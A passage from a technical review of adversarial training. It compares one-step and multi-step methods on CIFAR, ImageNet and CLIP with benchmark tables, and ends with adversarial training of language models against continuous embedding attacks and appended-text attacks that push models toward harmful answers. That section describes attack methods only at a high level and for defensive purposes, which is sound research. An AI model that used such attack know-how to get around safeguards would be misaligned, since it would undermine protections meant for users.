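where η is a random change within the budget. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction, as they do everywhere if the loss is linear. FGSM then finds the exact maximum. To reduce the penalty, the program has to differentiate a gradient, which adds a lot of computation.

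Other methods penalise changes in the network's output. NuAT, which Sriramanan and colleagues proposed in 2021, collects the changes in the logits for a whole batch into a matrix. It then penalises the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. You and Lee derive a penalty of this kind from the loss itself. Write Δ for the change in the logits that the attack causes, q for the softmax probabilities on the clean picture and e for a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Then

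$$L(x+\delta)\;\le\;L(x)+\Delta^{\top}(q-e)+\tfrac14\|\Delta\|_2^2$$

because cross-entropy is convex in the logits and its curvature there never exceeds ½. For example, if an attack moves the logits of a two-class network from (2, 0) to (0, 1) and the first class is correct, the loss rises from 0.13 to 1.31, and the bound is 1.73. You and Lee train on the bound in place of the loss and report that this made existing one-step methods more robust. The bound concerns only the δ that the attack returned, though. If the attack has become harmless, a small bound at that point does not limit the loss elsewhere in the box.

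LIET (Pan et al., 2025) targets label leaking by removing label information during training, so the network should have less of a pattern from which to infer the correct label.

### Adapting the step size

*SORA* builds on the explanation that a collapsed network has overfitted to one step size, and provides some of the evidence for it. A network trained on plain FGSM with a budget of 8 correctly classified 91% of FGSM pictures at a budget of 5 but only 38% at a budget of 3, so the shorter step did much more damage.

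The method, also called SORA, estimates how far a step should go before the loss starts to fall. Let g be the gradient at the attack's starting point, p the signs of its entries and g′ the gradient at the point the attack reaches. Along the direction p, the slope of the loss is ‖g‖₁ at the start of the step and pᵀg′ at the end. SORA keeps a running average v of the ratio of these slopes and sets the largest permitted step to

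$$\alpha^{*}=\min\Big(\alpha_{\max},\;\frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\Big),\qquad v\approx\frac{p^{\top}g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

If the loss is quadratic and α₀ is the size of the step just taken, the fraction gives the exact peak. In the earlier example, with a loss of 3 + d − 1.2d², the slope falls from 1 at d = 0 to −1.4 at d = 1. The ratio is −1.4, so the fraction is 1/(1 + 1.4), or about 0.42, which is where the loss is highest.

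SORA simplifies this by fixing α₀ at 0.02, about 5 on the 0–255 scale, and α_max at twice the budget. At a budget of 8, the limit α* stays at 16 until v drops below about 0.68, then falls to about 10 at v = 0.5 and 5 at v = 0. The attack starts from a random point and draws a separate step for each pixel value, uniformly between 0 and α*. Computing the gradient g′ takes no extra pass, because the backward pass that updates the weights can continue to the pixels. That pass runs after the current batch has been attacked, so SORA uses g′ for the next batch.

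On CIFAR-10, the limit stayed at its maximum except in a few early batches, so SORA's adaptive part had almost no effect. The method was essentially a random start with random step sizes.

### Resetting the weights

Pan resets the weights to their running average because, as described earlier, the average stayed robust while the current weights collapsed. After every epoch, the program measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. If the current weights score more than 8 points below their best result so far, the program replaces them with the average. It does this at most five times, with at least three epochs between resets.

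The threshold of 8 lies between the largest dip in healthy runs, 6.5 points, and the smallest first dip in a collapse, 9.6 points. In one run, a threshold of 8 gave a final accuracy of 50.6% under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, when the average had deteriorated too, and the run ended at 7.9%. Pan also reset the same run at a fixed epoch without a detector and obtained 50.0%, so the reset itself accounts for the recovery.

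Resetting does not stop plain FGSM training from collapsing, because the average drifts along with the weights. Pan therefore applies resetting to a different one-step method, which trains on the cross-entropy of the clean images plus two penalties on changes in the logits, one of which is NuAT's. This method needs three forward passes per update.

### The FastAT Benchmark

Papers that introduce one-step methods use different networks, training lengths and data, so their scores are hard to compare. In the FastAT Benchmark, published in April 2026, Pan and Yao reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase and trained each under the same conditions. They used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and PreActResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet. Each run lasted 100 epochs, with the same optimiser and learning-rate schedule and no extra or synthetic images. They repeated each run with three random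 seeds.

The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack at an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 1,996 s |
| Free training | 44.3% | 21.8% | 13.5% | 1,979 s |
| FGSM, random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 1,902 s |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 1,941 s |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 5,612 s |
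| FGSM-PGI | 49.9% | 26.3% | 19.6% | 2,647 s |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 2,937 s |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 2,605 s |
| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% | 6,954 s |
| PGD, weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 7,027 s |

N-FGSM scores more than ten points higher than plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 and takes no longer. GradAlign scores about the same as N-FGSM there but takes almost three times as long, and on Tiny-ImageNet it took 26% longer than PGD training. The fastest method on CIFAR-10 was FGSM-RS-CS, a random-start variant that penalizes sudden changes in the loss. It reached 48.6% in 1,824 seconds.

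NuAT had the highest one-step score on CIFAR-10, but the lowest on CIFAR-100 and one of the lowest on Tiny-ImageNet. Someone choosing a method from CIFAR-10 results alone could have picked NuAT despite its low scores on the other two datasets.

### Comparing like with like

The table lists PGD with and without weight averaging, and the comparison with N-FGSM depends on which row is used. Weight averaging raised PGD's robust accuracy by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on Tiny-ImageNet, and added about one minute of training on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM beats plain PGD by 3.4 points but trails averaged PGD by 2.7.

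Pan and Yao state that they applied averaging to every method, yet they list PGD with and without it. Their memory measurements suggest that plain PGD was the exception. On CIFAR-10, it used 1.30 GB and averaged PGD used 1.39 GB, presumably because of the extra copy of the weights. Every one-step method used at least 1.39 GB. Pan's later paper also says that averaging had rescued plain FGSM's score in the benchmark. It is therefore fairer to compare the one-step methods with averaged PGD.

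LIET trails it by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on CIFAR-100, and leads by 0.1 on Tiny-ImageNet. The standard deviations across seeds are 0.09 to 0.17 points, so the deficit on CIFAR-10 is probably real, while the two methods are level on Tiny-ImageNet. Under 50-step PGD, LIET leads on all three datasets, by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10, so testing with PGD alone would have reversed the ranking on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

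PGD also gives higher clean accuracy than LIET. On CIFAR-100, the LIET network classified 50.5% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 57.6% for averaged PGD. The gap was 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on Tiny-ImageNet. FGSM-PGI lost less clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, reaching 56.6%, and its robust accuracy was 0.6 points below PGD's.

The benchmark may understate the gap for two reasons. Pan and Yao helped develop LIET and may have tuned it better than the other methods. The number of steps in their PGD training is also unknown, and a longer or better-tuned attack might have done better. However, separate runs in *SORA* give a similar figure for N-FGSM. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 kept 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack after N-FGSM training and 46.5% after ten-step PGD training, a gap of 2.5 points.

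### A claim to have overtaken PGD

Pan reports that the weight-reset method closes the remaining gap. Under the benchmark's protocol, it scored 50.5% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the same as averaged PGD after rounding. It scored 27.2% on CIFAR-100 and 20.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, 0.3 and 0.7 points above PGD. A CIFAR-10 run took 1.05 hours, about half as long as PGD training. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 79.7%, 2.7 points below averaged PGD.

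These figures come from one author, Pan, who also co-wrote the benchmark and LIET. The scores for the other methods come from the benchmark's earlier runs. Pan tuned the strength of the penalties separately for each dataset. On CIFAR-100, NuAT's penalty at the strength that worked on CIFAR-10 reduced robust accuracy to 11.2%. The tables list AutoAttack scores for the settings Pan tried. If Pan used those scores to choose the settings and they came from the test images, the small lead over PGD on CIFAR-100 could partly reflect that selection.

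The resets also contributed less than the method's description suggests. None occurred in the reported CIFAR-100 runs or in the runs behind the Tiny-ImageNet score, so those results come from the penalties alone. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs without the reset rule collapsed and ended at about 7.5%, while all four runs with it stayed robust. But the program reset the weights in only one of those four. The other run that had collapsed without the rule stayed robust with it, even though no reset took place. Pan acknowledges that adding measurements to a run changes its random numbers and can change which runs collapse. Pan also calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

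### Collapses that the scores hide

The benchmark reports the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images, not the final weights. A run can therefore collapse and still score respectably, as plain FGSM did with 37.3% on CIFAR-10. Plain FGSM training collapsed in all three of Pan's runs under the same protocol. In *SORA*, the same kind of network scored 0.0% under AutoAttack after plain FGSM training. The benchmark's FGSM network also had a clean accuracy of only 69.2%, about ten points below most of the other one-step networks, which suggests that its best checkpoint came from early in training.

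Keeping the best checkpoint is a sensible way to get a usable network, but it requires running a multi-step attack throughout training. Running ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out pictures takes 10,000 gradient evaluations per epoch. One-step training on the other 49,000 pictures takes 98,000, so the check adds about a tenth to the computation. One-step training still keeps most of its computational advantage over PGD training, for which researchers usually run the same check.

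Detecting the collapse early may be possible with less computation. *SORA* describes a measure called PertAlign that needs almost no extra computation. It is the cosine similarity between the gradients g and g′ in SORA's step-size rule. In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under PGD visibly diverged from accuracy under FGSM. That leaves time to switch to PGD for a while or return to earlier weights.

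Both kinds of check can miss a collapse. One of Pan's collapsed networks still scored 59.2% under ten-step PGD on the held-out pictures, and its attack direction agreed well with PGD's. On the test pictures, its accuracy under 50-step PGD was only 25.6%. Pan concludes that the network had memorised the held-out pictures, which seems unlikely because it never trained on them. Gradient masking strong enough to defeat ten-step PGD but not 50-step PGD would also fit the figures.

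### Luck, tuning and memory

The random start is the least reliable of the common repairs. Its CIFAR-10 score in the benchmark had a standard deviation of 5.3 points over three seeds, which two runs at about 46% and one at 37% would produce. Its results also depend on the network. In *SORA*, random-start training on CIFAR-10 gave 42.5% under AutoAttack with PreActResNet-18, an average of 14.2% with ResNet-18 (some runs collapsed), and 0.0% with a WideResNet-28, which has much wider layers.

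LIET and FGSM-PGI varied by 0.15 points or less on CIFAR-10, about as little as PGD, but three seeds are too few to rule out occasional failures. If one run in five collapsed, all three runs would still avoid collapse about half the time.

Tuning can use up the time that one-step training saves. On CIFAR-10, one averaged PGD run takes long enough for two LIET runs but not three. N-FGSM shows why tuning may be necessary. With its usual settings, it kept 48.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10 but only 18.8% on PathMNIST, a nine-class set of small colorectal tissue images. Halving the step size raised the PathMNIST figure to 37.1% but lowered the CIFAR-10 figure to 39.8%. *SORA* found no N-FGSM setting that did well on both.

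SORA's settings are less universal than the paper claims. Two of the three come from calibration on PathMNIST, where its lead over N-FGSM is largest. Raising α₀ from 0.02 to 0.05 there, with the other settings unchanged, reduced accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 19.9%.

Only some of the methods need a lot of memory. On Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM-PGI needed 18.6 GB, while LIET and PGD with averaging each needed 4.6 GB. Someone whose graphics card has little memory might be able to run PGD but not FGSM-PGI.

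### Other data and larger budgets

The benchmark covers ordinary photographs and a single budget. *SORA* also includes medical images, on which the one-step methods differ far more. The table gives the accuracy of PreActResNet-18 under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, except on TissueMNIST (greyscale images of kidney cells), where the budget is 3/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TissueMNIST | PathMNIST |
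|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| FGSM, random start | 42.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| N-FGSM | 44.0% | 21.8% | 48.2% | 1.9% |
| SORA | 43.8% | 21.6% | 47.1% | 35.5% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 42.3% | 20.7% | 46.8% | 40.8% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 46.2% | 22.9% | 48.6% | 50.7% |

Plain FGSM training can collapse even at a small budget, as it did on TissueMNIST at 3/255. The type of network can matter more than the budget. A small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, did not collapse under plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10. It kept 21.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 22.2% after two-step PGD training. But on PathMNIST, the same kind of network fell to 8.0% with plain FGSM.

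There is less evidence for budgets above 8/255. *SORA* trained CIFAR-10 networks at larger budgets and tested them with ten-step PGD. N-FGSM reached 37.5% accuracy at 12/255 and 29.2% at 16/255, while the SORA method reached 37.3% and 27.1%. MultiGrad, a one-step method that combines several gradients, fell from 36.7% to zero between the same two budgets. The experiment did not include PGD-trained networks for comparison. In another test, which used networks trained at 8/255, ten-step PGD training gave higher accuracy than N-FGSM, by 1.6 points when the attacker's budget was 9/255 and by 2.8 points when it was 17/255.

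The clearest evidence for using more than one step comes from PathMNIST. SORA reached 35.5% robust accuracy on it, 15 points below ten-step PGD training, although its clean accuracy was seven points higher. Two-step PGD scored 40.8%, better than every one-step method in the comparison, and it takes three gradient evaluations per update instead of two.

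## Which attacks are used to train large models

A gradient evaluation takes far more computation on a large ImageNet classifier than on a CIFAR-10 network. ImageNet pictures, usually resized to 224 by 224 pixels, have 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10 pictures, and the training set contains over a million pictures instead of 50,000. A group with a fixed amount of computing time can spend it on more attack steps, a larger network, more data or more passes through the data. On ImageNet, attacks of two or three steps have largely replaced the 30-step attacks of 2018.

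### From 30 steps to two or three

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes the first PGD training on ImageNet. The model was Inception v3, which Kurakin and colleagues had tried to train with iterative attacks, without success. Fifty machines each computed gradients for 32 images at a time, and three more served as backups.

*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) used an attack with 30 steps of size 1/255 and a budget of 16/255. Training on 128 graphics cards took about 38 hours for a ResNet-101 and 52 hours for a ResNet-152. On a single card, the ResNet-152 would have taken about nine months. A two-step attack would require 3 gradient evaluations per update instead of 31, so if training time were proportional to the number of evaluations, the 52 hours would fall to about five.

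By 2022 the usual perturbation budget on ImageNet was 4/255. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) trained a ViT-B/16, a mid-sized vision transformer, with two PGD steps and tested it with 40. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) used five steps of size 2/255 but made only ten passes through the data.

*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) seems to have trained with a single-step attack, since its learning curves show accuracy under FGSM on both training and validation images. Its ConvNeXt-T, a small convolutional network, kept 44.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. If training did use only one step, it avoided the collapse that often occurs in plain FGSM training at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

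The best-known three-step networks come from the ARES project, described in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023). *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compares four of these networks with human judgements and reports that all four were trained on three-step PGD at 4/255. Three trained for 300 passes, and the fourth, a ResNet-101, had a shorter schedule.

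The largest run is by Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. They trained a ViT-g/14, a giant vision transformer, mostly on the web dataset DataComp-1B. Their list of models gives the model's attack steps as "2/3", which probably means two in the first stage and three in the later ones. The first stage used 5.12 billion samples at 84 by 84 pixels, and the later stages used about 45 million at higher resolutions.

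Using small pictures saves more computation than shortening the attack could. This transformer cuts a picture into patches 14 pixels wide, so an 84-pixel picture has 36 patches and a 224-pixel one has 256. Each gradient evaluation in the first stage therefore takes about a seventh of the computation it would take at 224 pixels. That stage needs about 15 billion evaluations with two attack steps and would need about 159 billion with 30.

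The table puts the main runs together. The ResNet-152 score comes from Xie and Yuille, who trained that architecture with the same attack settings.

| Network | Budget | Attack steps in training | Length of training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 16/255 | 30 | 52 hours on 128 cards | 39.2% |
| ViT-B (2022) | 4/255 | 5 | 10 passes | 34.6% |
| Swin-B (2022) | 4/255 | 5 | 10 passes | 38.6% |
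| ResNet-101 (ARES) | 4/255 | 3 | Under 300 passes | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 (ARES) | 4/255 | 3 | 300 passes | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L (ARES) | 4/255 | 3 | 300 passes | 60.1% |
| Swin-L (ARES) | 4/255 | 3 | 300 passes | 62.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | 4/255 | 2 or 3 | 5.12 billion small pictures, then larger ones | 71.0% |

Swin is a family of transformers that process a picture in local windows. The first score is not comparable with the others, because Xie and Yuille's attack had to make the network choose a particular wrong class, picked at random, while AutoAttack, used for the other scores, counts any mistake. According to *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, a 4/255 attack that counts any mistake is harder to defend against than Xie and Yuille's at 16/255.

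### Fewer steps, longer training

The two ViT-B rows show that the number of attack steps is a poor guide to total computation. Training with five steps for ten passes takes 60 gradient evaluations per training picture. Training with three steps for 300 passes takes 1,200, which is 20 times as many. The network trained with the weaker, three-step attack scored 15 points higher under AutoAttack.

A similar gap appears for Swin-B. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* lists a Swin-B from the EasyRobust software library that trained for 300 passes and kept 47.4% accuracy, nearly nine points more than the Swin-B in the table. EasyRobust's developers had not published a paper on their training methods, so the number of attack steps may differ too. Data augmentation and other settings also vary between these runs, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of longer training.

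If three-step training had left a hidden weakness, accuracy would drop sharply between PGD and AutoAttack, like SSAT's 13-point drop on CIFAR-10. The ARES networks lost much less between 100-step PGD and AutoAttack: 1.6 points for Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, 2.5 for ViT-B/16 and 4.3 for ResNet-101. The ViT-B trained with five steps lost 2.9 points, so using three steps instead did not widen the gap on this architecture.

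None of these results measures how much the same network would gain from more attack steps at 4/255. The closest controlled evidence is from Xie and Yuille, who gained 3.3 points by going from 5 steps to 30 at 16/255. The gain at 4/255 should be smaller, because the loss is closer to linear over a smaller range of perturbations.

### The leading entries on RobustBench

RobustBench ranks robust networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined all 186 adversarially trained networks in four RobustBench rankings and found that the newest dated from 2024. The MeanSparse method led all four rankings.

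| Ranking | Leading network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy before MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.8% | 62.1% | 59.6% |

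*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) adds an operation before each activation function in networks that other groups had already trained, so it is not a training attack. The operation replaces any internal value within a set threshold of its channel's average with that average. With an average of 2 and a threshold of 1, for instance, every value between 1 and 3 becomes 2. An attacker can then no longer use small variations around the average, which carry little information about the class.

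The ImageNet leader is the ARES Swin-L with MeanSparse added, so its training attack was three-step PGD. For the other three leaders, Amini and colleagues say only that the starting networks were adversarially trained. They also report that MeanSparse helps regardless of which method produced the training examples, so its lead is not evidence that one training attack is better than another.

The last two to three points of these scores are also less reliable than the rest. MeanSparse's output does not change with its input inside the flattened range, so the gradient there is zero. RobustBench generally excludes defences whose input gradients are zero, because many of them only make gradient attacks harder. MeanSparse meets this rule because it leaves most of the network's gradient intact. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that it masks the gradient to some extent, but they found that it also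 helped against attacks that use no gradients. Attacks designed with full knowledge of MeanSparse lowered the scores only slightly.

The unmodified Swin-L scored 62.3% on the 1,000 pictures that Reznik and colleagues used and 59.6% on RobustBench. With 1,000 pictures, the sampling error is about 1.5 points, so chance could account for much of this difference. The 62.3% is easy to confuse with the 62.1% that the MeanSparse version scored on RobustBench.

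The highest published score is missing from the ranking. Wang and colleagues' ViT-g/14 scored 71.0%, which their abstract reports as 11.4 points above the previous L-infinity record. It was trained with at most three attack steps, but on far more data than the networks on the ImageNet list. Bunzel notes that 29 of those networks used only the standard training set. The ViT-g/14's higher score could come from the extra data, the size of the network or both.

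### Image-text models

CLIP learned to match images to their captions from over 400 million pairs. Its image encoder turns an image into a vector, and its text encoder does the same for text. To classify an image, a program compares the image's vector with the vector of a text for each class and picks the class with the highest cosine similarity.

An attack on CLIP changes the pixels so that the picture matches the wrong text. Suppose a picture has similarities of 0.30 with "dog" and 0.25 with "cat". CLIP divides the similarities by a small number, called the temperature, before the softmax. With a temperature of 0.01, the gap of 0.05 becomes a gap of 5 between logits, and "dog" gets a probability of 99.3%. If the attack moves the similarities to 0.27 and 0.28, its probability falls to 27%.

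Recent work on CLIP uses PGD for adversarial training. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes the usual fine-tuning procedure, which computes new adversarial images during training and updates only the image encoder. Because the attack changes only the images, a program can compute the text embeddings once and run just the image encoder at each attack step. Each step still requires one forward and one backward pass through a large network.

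*AGFT* (2026) also uses PGD, but it trains the model to reproduce the probabilities that CLIP gave before fine-tuning, instead of the correct label for each altered picture as in ordinary adversarial training. This is meant to keep the match between pictures and text that CLIP had learned. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* argues that fine-tuning on a set of labelled classes differs so much from CLIP's original training that it weakens the image encoder and limits how well its robustness carries over to other data.

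*Double Visual Defense* (2025) avoids that difference by training on adversarial pictures from the start of pretraining. Its model, ΔCLIP, learns to find the right caption for pictures that an attack has altered to match the wrong one. The paper reports that ΔCLIP is much more robust than CLIP and still classifies well on new tasks. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, also became more robust when it used ΔCLIP as its image encoder. But adversarial training multiplies the computation of a training run, so an extra attack step adds far more computation to web-scale pretraining than to a much shorter fine-tuning run.

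These papers differ more in their data and training loss than in their attack, so their results give little evidence on whether CLIP needs two attack steps or ten. Results from small classifiers may not apply to CLIP, because its loss compares each image with many texts.

### Language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can change a pixel value by a tiny amount in the direction of the gradient, but can't change a token by a tiny amount. A discrete attack, which changes the text itself, therefore has to search among possible texts and run the model on many of them.

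A discrete search over texts takes a similar amount of computation to the Carlini-Wagner search. Suppose it tests 20,000 candidate texts for one example, and a forward pass takes a third as long as a full gradient evaluation. The search then takes as long as about 6,700 gradient evaluations, compared with ten for a ten-step gradient attack. Training would repeat the search for every example at every update.

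Inside the model, each token becomes a list of numbers called an embedding, and these numbers can change smoothly. A continuous attack leaves the text unchanged and searches for a small change to the embeddings that makes a harmful answer more likely. *MixAT* (2025) writes this as a search inside a ball of radius ε, which is the inner maximisation of PGD training with embeddings in place of pixels. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work that applied such changes to BERT, a language model that predates current chat models.

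*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux and Günnemann, 2024) presents two adversarial training methods. CAT combines a loss for resisting continuous attacks on a set of harmful requests with a loss on ordinary data that keeps the model useful. CAPO adapts a method for learning from preferences and needs no ordinary data.

They report that continuous attacks are orders of magnitude more efficient to compute than discrete ones, and that the robustness gained by training on them extends to discrete attacks. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) also reports a considerable improvement against discrete attacks.

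That transfer from embedding attacks to text attacks was not guaranteed, because the two search different sets. Most points in the ball around an input's embedding correspond to no text, so much of the training teaches the model to resist changes that no user could type. Replacing one word may also move the embedding far outside the ball. The L2 and L-infinity norms are mismatched in a similar way, and a model that resists one attack still needs a separate test against the other.

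Evidence that robustness transfers from continuous to discrete attacks does not show that continuous training is equivalent to discrete training. *MixAT* adds some discrete attacks to continuous ones to make models more robust, which suggests that continuous attacks alone leave some weaknesses. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this mixture runs in about the same time as CAT and CAPO. It may therefore be practical to include a small share of compute-heavy examples where a full set would take too much compute, much as the graded schedules for image classifiers used PGD only at the end of training.

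Another way to save computation is to train on shorter attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* cites theoretical and experimental work by Fu and colleagues on attacks that add text to the end of a request. Training on short added text protected models against longer added text, with the length they could resist growing as the square of the training length. If this holds widely, models can be trained on much shorter attacks than they will face.

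### Stated and inferred reasons

Researchers mostly cite computation as the reason for their choice of training attack. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* and *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* both state that computation grows in proportion to the number of attack steps, and both used more machines to handle it. Wang and colleagues wanted to keep computation manageable when adversarially training giant models on web-scale data. Xhonneux and Günnemann chose continuous attacks because discrete ones take too much computation at every update.

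Some of the reasons that papers give are for other choices. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* cut training to ten passes to save experimental time, but that doesn't explain why it used five steps. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* chose a budget of 4/255 because it is the most common for ImageNet.

In their review of earlier work, Amini and colleagues write that FGSM makes adversarial training simpler but does not generalise to more complex attacks, whereas PGD takes more computation and generalises better. This is a reason to prefer several steps to one for robustness, but it does not establish how many to use.

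The smaller budget probably also made short attacks acceptable, although this is an inference from the arithmetic. An attack from the clean picture needs 16 steps of size 1 to reach the edge of the box when the budget is 16, but only two steps of size 2 when the budget is 4. Recomputing the gradient also matters less at a small budget, as explained earlier.

The view that longer training and more data use computation better than extra attack steps is also an inference. The highest ImageNet scores fit this view, but they come from networks that differ in several ways at once. A direct test would train two copies of one large network with the same total number of gradient evaluations, one with three attack steps and the other with ten steps and fewer passes through the data.
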